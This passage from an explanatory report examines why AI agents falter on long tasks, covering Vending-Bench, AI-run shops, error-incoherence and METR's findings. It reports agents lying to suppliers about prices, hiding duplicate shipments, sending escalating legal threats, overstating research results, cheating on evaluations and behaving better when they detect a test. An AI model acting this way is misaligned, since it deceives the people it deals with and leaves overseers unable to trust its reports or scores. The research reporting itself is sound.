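| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | not given |

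The OSWorld comparisons are the least convincing, because the new scaffold could use the command line as well as the screen, while the old one worked one screen action at a time. Extra tokens might explain some of the gain on WeaveBench, but they can't explain the gain on its 17 game tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 with a third fewer tokens. All the comparisons change the list, the fresh windows and the auditor together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

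Whatever the last executor learned is also lost with each fresh window unless it was recorded on the list. If one executor discovers that a program freezes when it opens two files at once, the next may have to discover it again. With the new scaffold, Opus scored slightly lower on 5 of the 17 game tasks, and Qwen scored lower on 6, falling from 0.95 to 0.83 on a rhythm game. Ma and colleagues found that the scaffold helps most when a task involves many things that depend on one another and change over time. It helps less, and sometimes hurts, on short analytical problems, where success depends on whether the model can do the hard part.

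### Learning from one job to the next

None of these remedies changes the model. Its parameters, also called weights, stay fixed while it works, and everything it learns on a job is in its context window or in a file. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can therefore have a very large context window but no long-term memory, if every session starts blank. An employee who spends six months on a program gets much faster at working on it, but an agent without notes has to learn the program again each session. Such systems lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after training ends.

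In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning in AI models a "huge huge problem" and predicted that it would hold back general AI for more than a few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. His example was writing an essay with a language model. The model's suggestions were bad until he had rewritten a few paragraphs himself. They then began to reflect his taste, but the model lost what it had learned when the session ended. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that teaching these skills in advance would make little sense if models that learn as people do were really close.

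Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning was a major bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that much of the problem came from how Patel used the model. If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach it a style, Patel could save good examples and supply them at the start of each session. That seems right for an essay, because a few pages of examples contain most of what the model needs. Saved examples work less well for knowledge that nobody has collected. A maintainer who has reviewed thousands of changes to a program can often tell which new change will cause trouble, but may be unable to write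 down how they can tell.

In February 2026, Amodei said that learning within the context window falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, as Mowshowitz relays in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. How much a model can learn this way depends on how much text fits in the window. Heumann's agents used more than 500 billion tokens in three months, and the largest window in the NVIDIA tests, 512,000 tokens, would hold about a millionth of that. Most of the 500 billion were probably the same text reread, so the window would hold a much larger share of the distinct text, but three months of work would still have to be summarized somehow. Mowshowitz also defended the training environments, arguing that they work and that learning on the job so far doesn't. He asked what would happen to an agent's experience when its developer replaces the model every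 two months.

If someone solves continual learning, measuring agents will get harder. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, notes that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. A time horizon measured at release would be a poor guide to the abilities of an agent that had since spent six months working in one company. By August 2026, Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, was discussing how such agents would change the industry.

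In November 2026, Patel forecast much faster progress than his 2025 argument suggested. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports him saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months away". He also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. The new forecast makes models' inability to learn on the job look less like a lasting barrier, since AI systems that do research as well as the best people could work on continual learning themselves, but it isn't evidence that models can learn on the job now.

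## Inconsistent behavior in long runs

An agent can also fail on a long task even when its context window holds all the information it needs, including the goal, the plan and the latest results. It may contradict an earlier decision, repeat a failed action, switch to a different goal or stop early. Chen and colleagues describe this as a lack of coherence, meaning that the agent's actions don't stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and plan.

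One way to tell a lost fact from lost coherence is to give the fact back and see whether the agent's behavior recovers. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes such a case at a San Francisco shop run by an agent named Luna. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and spent months sending warnings and arranging training for a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal. The policy had been in storage all along, so this looks like a lost fact, although the question about fit also strongly hinted at dismissal.

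In a simulated business, other agents received a reminder to continue whenever they stopped using their tools, but some still refused.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests coherence with a job in which each step is easy. The agent runs a vending machine with 12 slots. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders from them by email and sets prices. A helper agent stands in for a person on site and does physical work such as stocking the machine and collecting the cash. Other software simulates the suppliers' replies and the customers, who buy less when prices are high and more on certain days of the week.

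Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. It typically uses about 25 million tokens and takes 5 to 10 real hours. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and search them. Each model had five runs, and one person with no experience of the task played for five hours for comparison.

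The models are now old, but the pattern of results is still instructive:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in only three of its five runs. If the other two ended at $500 or less, the three profitable runs must have averaged at least $3,360, so the published average of $2,218 falls between runs that went very well and runs that made little progress. o3-mini made money in four of its five runs, but its average was less than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

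Most of the failures began with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon, but the agents treated the error as a crisis and responded in very different ways.

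In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. When the $2 fee kept being charged, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, and it answered further reminders by insisting that the business was dead. It had lost $24 and still had $476, by its own count. In another run, it attributed poor sales to the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new location. o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, then emailed the supplier every day with legal threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. Its context window filled with dozens of similar threats, so self-conditioning, the tendency to continue in the manner of one's earlier mistakes, may have kept this going.

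### Did the agents run out of room?

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the breakdowns came when the 30,000-token window filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not fully explain the breakdowns.

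The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 but whose window filled on day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, so its figures may come from a single run. Excluding it raises the correlation to 0.81 across the other eight models, but even a high correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns. A model that writes more each day fills its window sooner, and it also uses up its 2,000 messages sooner, which leaves it fewer days to make sales.

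Other evidence supports the conclusion better. GPT-4o mini had the same trouble with a window of 10,000 tokens, and did worse with 60,000 than with 30,000, so a larger window didn't help. In the transcripts, the trouble also usually began when the agent misread a recent email, not when it lost an old one. Forgetting could still have made recovery harder. Once the window is full, every new message pushes out an old one, and an agent that has written fifty emails about a crisis may no longer be able to see the delivery notice that would resolve it.

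### The 2026 standings

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder, though it gives the agent better tools for notes and reminders. Suppliers may overcharge or try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money in the bank at the end.

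OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average on Vending-Bench, $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. The GPT-6 Sol figure comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026). Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5's $11,182, so a newer model doesn't always do better than the one it replaces.

Complete breakdowns seem to have become rare among the leading models. Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year. Probably none of GPT-6 Astra's runs collapsed, because the published margin on its result is ±$1,074, and even one run that collapsed and ended near $500 would have pushed the standard error above $2,500.

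These agents still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average. Since the best agents now keep working to the end, most of this gap probably comes from what they buy, what they pay for it and how they price it, rather than from inconsistent behavior.

Spending more on a run doesn't guarantee a better year either. GPT-6 Sol's runs cost $104 each and Opus 5.5's cost $476, but these are different models, so the comparison can't show what a larger budget would do for either one.

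The final balance is also an imperfect measure of coherence because deceiving people can raise it. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged the lower amounts. Models also often misremember prices. To separate lies from memory errors, Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the context window then, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, which is coherent but undesirable behavior.

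Agents may still struggle to run larger businesses. *AutoVend* (October 2026) is a benchmark in which one agent manages 20 machines in different kinds of places, all supplied from a shared warehouse. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that restocks according to fixed rules. The program's consistency may be part of its advantage, but its rules may also just be better than the agents' decisions.

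### Real shops

Andon Labs also lets agents run real businesses. In the earliest trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. According to The Next Web, a second phase with a newer model and better tools for tracking customers and stock mostly eliminated losing weeks. The agent was still naive about contracts and impostors.

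Luna's shop, Andon Market, is a larger test. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and two human employees to manage. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the current best models.

Many of the mistakes made by Luna, the AI that runs a store in San Francisco, are inconsistencies. Every version of its logo came out slightly different. It lost the staff schedule the day after opening and emailed all the employees to ask someone to come in. Two visitors from a Boston hospital needed about two weeks of email to buy two mugs, during which payment links failed and Luna gave contradictory instructions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that Luna repeatedly mistakes an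 electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. Luna might have avoided repeating the request if it had written down the clerk's first answer and read it before asking again.

By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. The loss is weak evidence about coherence, because five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would account for nearly all of it if Luna pays the rent from that budget. A human manager with the same location and an unusual selection of books, candles and games might also have lost money.

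Agents running these businesses also make errors that don't come from inconsistency. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on Mona, an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. Both orders served the goal of running a café, but Mona didn't know, or failed to consider, what the kitchen could cook and what belongs in a sandwich.

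### Measuring inconsistency between attempts

Stories from shops can't show whether inconsistency becomes more common as tasks get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias and no variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when all the error comes from bias, to 1, when it all comes from variance.

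The software tasks show how this works. Hägele and colleagues record each test of the agent's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the target is always 1. Suppose an agent passes a certain test in 70 percent of its attempts:

- Its average result is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the target, so bias² is 0.09.
- The variance of a result that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.
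- The total error is 0.30, the same as the failure rate, and error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7.

For a single test, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate. Across many tests, it is the chance that an agent that has just failed a test would pass it on an independent second attempt. A high value means the agent often fails at things it can do.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. For multiple choice, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula based on the probability a model gives each option. Two other versions gave similar results.

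Errors were more variable on questions where the models reasoned longer and on software tasks where they took more actions. To check whether this was just because harder questions need more reasoning, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning for that question, and split the software attempts by number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups scored about the same.

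An agent's error-incoherence can rise on longer attempts while its average score stays the same. For example, if its short attempts always pass test A and always fail test B, its average score is 50 percent and its error-incoherence is 0. If its long attempts pass each test half the time, the average score is still 50 percent, but the error-incoherence is 0.5.

The result doesn't show that reasoning longer makes models less consistent. An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, or because the model is going back and forth between two answers. When Hägele and colleagues set a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that long reasoning is more a sign of inconsistency than a cause of it.

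Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as model size increased.

### What the ratio leaves out

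Error-incoherence doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 0.25. Another with a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08 has a total error of 0.10 and an error-incoherence of 0.80. Almost anyone would prefer the second model because it is wrong less often and varies less, even though its error-incoherence is more than three times as high.

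A rising ratio can even reflect progress. If a small model always fails a hard test and a larger one passes it half the time, error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. This effect may explain some of the increase on hard questions.

The ratio also compares separate attempts, whereas coherence in a long task depends on behavior within a single attempt. If an agent misread its delivery email and closed the business in every run, always ending with $476, its error-incoherence would be 0, even though it behaved incoherently in each run. Conversely, two runs can each follow a sensible plan from start to finish and make different mistakes. Vending-Bench seems to involve both shared and varying errors, since agents made the same misreading in many runs but reacted to it differently.

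Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their own discussion gives a strong reason to doubt this. Part of a model's bias can come from training that rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. They believe their tasks had no meaningful error of this sort, but they worry that if training goals are badly specified, it would come to dominate as other errors shrink. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks often enough to suggest that such errors are already common. A model that cheats whenever it sees an opening might also score as incoherent, because it doesn't see one in every attempt.

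### Goal drift

Researchers use the term "goal drift" for a gradual departure from an assigned goal. The drift is bias if agents move toward the same substitute goal in every run, such as passing the visible tests rather than matching the original program, and variance if they drift in a different direction each time.

Hägele and colleagues studied the wandering kind of inconsistency in a task where the distance from the goal can be measured. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it hard to descend in a straight line. Each training example paired a position with the program's next step. In the test, a network started from a new position and took each step from where its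 last one had ended, without correction.

Error-incoherence rose with each step for networks of every size. Small networks eventually failed to follow the path and stalled, which limited their scatter. Larger ones got closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there consistently. The experiment shows how drift can arise, but not how much to expect from a current agent, because these networks only predicted strings of digits and couldn't reread their instructions as Heumann's agents did every hour.

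An agent can also stop trying to do its task. In one variation of Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini five times at each of three daily fees, $0, $2 and $5. Removing the fee should have made the business easier, but sales didn't increase. The agent seemed to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day instead of trying to sell. Its instructions hadn't changed, but without a shrinking balance, its record contained less to prompt it to act.

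### Can anyone see a breakdown coming?

On a task that takes days, a warning halfway through would prevent a lot of wasted work. Chen and colleagues find that a single pass or fail result at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers increasingly examine the whole run instead.

A drop in activity is the most obvious warning sign, but it comes too late to be much help, because an agent that has stopped ordering stock is already failing. In the original Vending-Bench, all the main models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days, though the averages fell partly because some runs had already ended. o3-mini's periods of low activity coincided with a decline in its net worth around day 150.

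Hägele and colleagues found that attempts longer than the median scored about as well as shorter ones, which counts against treating unusual length as a reason to stop an attempt. Long attempts are harder to predict, but stopping them would discard as many good results as bad ones.

The scaffold can detect some signs of trouble with simple rules. A few lines of code could have flagged o3-mini after ten messages in a row without a valid tool call, instead of letting it send 1,300. A check for repeated emails to the same supplier would have caught Haiku. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run also showed an early sign. Around message 190, it was searching for emergency contacts at a company that didn't exist, about 50 messages before it announced that it was closing the business.

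Warning signs are easy to find in transcripts chosen because the runs went badly. Testing whether they are useful would require setting a rule in advance, applying it to new runs and counting how often it also interrupts agents that were doing fine. Even when the rule correctly detects a failing run, someone still has to decide what to do next. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. Hundreds of its later messages were pleas for something else to do and descriptions of itself in the third person. At message 1,081 it used the date on an old email to infer that its goods had arrived, and it started selling again. A rule that ended runs that looked hopeless would have prevented this recovery, but a fresh context window and a list of what was in storage might have restarted sales 800 messages earlier.

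## Tasks without quick and reliable feedback

Agents do best on work that a program can check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. These projects include rebuilding a program, looking for security flaws and making code run faster. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, avoiding detection and anticipating an adversary's actions.

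An agent's work has to be checked both in training, because reinforcement learning depends on judging each attempt, and at run time, because the agent needs to see its mistakes in order to fix them. A good set of tests can be used for both. But if an agent has to choose between two research directions, the developer has no program that can determine during training which choice was better, and the agent may work for weeks before a result shows that it chose badly.

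### Why long tasks teach slowly

The verdict on an attempt is often just a pass or a fail. Such a verdict carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in a verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 10 percent of the time and 0.08 bits when it passes 1 percent of the time. One more failure from a model that nearly always fails therefore adds very little information for training.

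Long attempts also produce fewer verdicts. In 1,000 hours of running time, an agent can make 10,000 six-minute attempts but only 100 ten-hour ones. If it passes half of the short tasks, the verdicts carry 10,000 bits. If it passes 1 percent of the long ones, they carry about 8 bits, and there is only one success to learn from. (These are hours of the agent's time. A ten-hour attempt may be at a job that would take a person weeks.)

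A developer can make up for some of this with compute. A hundred copies of the agent working on ten-hour tasks produce as many verdicts per hour as one copy working on six-minute tasks, at a hundred times the price. But each attempt still takes ten hours. If training takes 1,000 rounds and each round has to wait for attempts by the latest version of the model, training takes about four days with six-minute tasks and about 14 months with ten-hour ones. Developers can save time by also training on attempts that slightly older versions started, though these are less informative about the current version's mistakes.

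It is also harder to tell which actions caused a long attempt to succeed or fail. A ten-hour attempt might contain a thousand actions, and the simplest kind of reinforcement learning makes all of them more likely after a pass and less likely after a failure. If one wrong assumption in the first hour ruined the attempt, training also makes hundreds of sensible actions less likely. These errors average out over many attempts, because sensible actions appear more often in attempts that pass, but there are few attempts to average over when tasks are long.

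### Getting more out of each attempt

The easiest improvement is to give partial credit. The number of gotree's 2,001 tests that a program passes can take 2,002 values, so it can carry up to 11 bits of information. In practice it carries less, because related tests tend to pass or fail together. Developers can also score the stages of a task separately, start the agent partway through, or train on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to long ones. But partial credit can reward the agent for a dead end, because a program that passes 1,900 tests might have a design that makes the other 101 impossible to pass.

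When a task has no tests, something else has to judge the work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, lists language-model judges, human preferences and simulated research worlds as options, and argues that these "fancy tricks" won't be enough. According to the post, even measuring progress on such work is notoriously hard. Evaluations have to rely on imperfect model judges, or on how much of a known human answer the model recovers, so most researchers probably go by their daily experience with the models. The post says that the experiment designs and new research ideas researchers get from models often need major changes.

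An imperfect judge causes the most trouble on hard tasks. Suppose a judge passes all good work but also passes 5 percent of bad work. If the agent does good work in half of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 500 good attempts and 25 bad ones, so about 5 percent of the rewards go to bad work. If the agent does good work only 2 percent of the time, the judge passes 20 good attempts and 49 bad ones, so 71 percent of the rewards go to bad work. Because agents succeed less often on long tasks, a judge that is good enough for short tasks can be useless for long ones.

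Human experts may make fewer mistakes, but they are slow. If an expert needs an hour to assess a research plan, 10,000 assessments take about five years of full-time work.

### METR's judgment tasks

For METR's November 2026 suite, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

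It is less clear how badly the models did at designing evaluations. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful, but the summary doesn't define the bar. The safest reading is that the best models are now close to producing an acceptable design, but METR's staff had not yet seen one they would want to use.

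The graders may also have been strict. METR's researchers design evaluations professionally and know which ones METR needs, so they might reject a sound design because it resembles one they already have. Newsroom America gives no score for people who attempted the same design task, which makes the result hard to interpret. Maintainers often reject human code that their own projects had accepted, and an evaluation probably leaves more room for disagreement than a small code change does.

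The philosophy task does have a human comparison, but no experiment can show that an argument deserves a seven rather than a five. Any standard has to come from people's opinions, so a model with unusual but defensible views would probably lose points. The result still matters for training, because a model that scored arguments as well as people do could supply some of the missing judgments.

Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but we can't say how fast it is, because there is no unit for measuring the gap between those ratings, whereas time horizons are measured in hours.

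### Agents doing research alone

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2 percent. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

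A lack of feedback can't fully explain these failures, since the agents could run experiments to measure whether a method helped. But an experiment tests only the idea the agent chose to try, and it helps much less with choosing the next one. When experiments are expensive, an agent can't try every idea.

Measurements can mislead too. METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimates that each percent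 takes people about 16 hours, so these gains were worth two or three days of human work.

Noisy measurements can mislead an agent. Suppose it tries 20 changes that make no difference, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 percent. On average, the best of the 20 will look like an improvement of about 3.7 percent. To confirm a real improvement of 1 percent, the agent would need around 32 runs with the change and 32 without it, so that the difference is twice its standard error. An agent that doesn't repeat its measurements will keep changes that do nothing and build on them.

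The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. Coming up with original ideas takes people a lot of time too. Two of the contest's most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, a task with even less feedback. The papers' original authors rejected both results. They knew the questions better than anyone, but they might have been biased toward their own answers, and two papers are a small sample. Still, the agents had no reviewer to tell them that their work was inadequate while they could still improve it, which might be why one declared its project finished hours early.

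### Twice the pace at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a finding that seems to be evidence against this. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the details in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that speeds up the development of better AI). METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the organization would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

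METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that about 80 percent of it comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

This is compatible with the poor results of agents working alone, because agents at Anthropic mostly work with people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as research assistants. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has a 10 percent chance of working, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten will work. This approach requires cheap experiments and someone who can recognize a good result, but nobody has to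 know in advance which idea is best. In Epoch AI's study, the agent had to come up with the ideas, decide which results were promising and report them accurately, without a person to correct it.

A doubled pace is also about what one would expect if agents sped up the engineering enormously and the judgment not at all. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

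1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

which equals 2 when f is about 0.55. The other 45 percent of the work, such as choosing directions and interpreting results, still takes as long as it used to. Even if the agents did their share instantly, the speed-up would only rise to 2.2.

This calculation is crude, since self-reported productivity is unreliable and the share of work that agents can do is growing. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

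OpenAI's figures also show that agents can be valuable without being able to work alone for long. Its agents fail at most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, yet when OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. In a separate question, it was 40 percent of the team's headcount. Testing an experimental tool now takes one day instead of several, according to TechRadar, although agents still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments.

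The exact size of the speed-up at Anthropic is open to doubt. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Toby Ord argues that the published scores show only a 1.4-fold speed-up after allowing for the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos, since larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that those scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. That seems right, but it means that outsiders can't check the main reasons.

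Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. The difference between the two companies may be real. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models than with its own earlier ones, and METR says Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

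A randomized trial would give clearer evidence than either company's trend line. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, includes a pilot from November 30 in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. A full trial could show how much a newer model helps people on a fixed task, but not whether it helps them choose a better task.

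### Passing the check without doing the work

Quick checks can be unreliable. METR reported in June 2025 that models were trying to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. Because of cheating, the largest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is now about 25 times the smallest. Mother Jones describes a wider tendency in frontier models to put high scores on evaluations ahead of what their designers want.

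How often this happens varies enormously between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google made both the third model and the last one, so cheating rates can differ almost eightfold between one company's models. This suggests that training on automatic checks does not inevitably cause cheating. The small differences at the top mean less, because if Gray Swan ran every scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 4 percent, about the same as Fable 5.2.

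The low rates might also be underestimates. A November study in METR's research notes covered 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves, and 36 capability evaluations, which test what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something about the environment looked fake. A model that recognizes a test of its honesty may behave better during the test than on real tasks.

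Cheating during training does the same damage as a lenient judge. When an agent rarely succeeds honestly, cheating can earn a large share of the rewards, and training then makes it more common. The risk is greater on long tasks because honest success is rarer, the agent has more time to find a flaw in the check, and a person must read a much longer record to catch the cheating. Hiding some of the tests, as MirrorCode does, helps, but hidden tests still miss any requirement that nobody thought to test.

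### Hard to train, or hard for today's models to check?

One explanation for models' weak judgment is that there are too few reliable assessments of their work to use in reinforcement learning. Another is that some tasks are hard to verify partly because today's models can't assess the results well. METR's researchers can read an evaluation design and tell whether it is good. If a model could do the same, evaluation design would become fairly easy to verify, and developers could train models on it.

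The pattern of recent progress supports the first explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Models that reason before answering improved about two to three times as fast as models that don't. The timing doesn't prove that training caused the faster progress, because developers also began using more run-time compute in the same few months.

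The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration even though a program can score it. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of set-up. So a task that is easy to check may not improve much faster unless developers train models for that kind of task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

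Mother Jones reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Anyone looking for such a difficult proof has to choose between approaches long before knowing which will work, which surely takes some kind of judgment. Models may therefore be able to learn good judgment in fields where the final result can be checked, even if nothing confirms the choices along the way.

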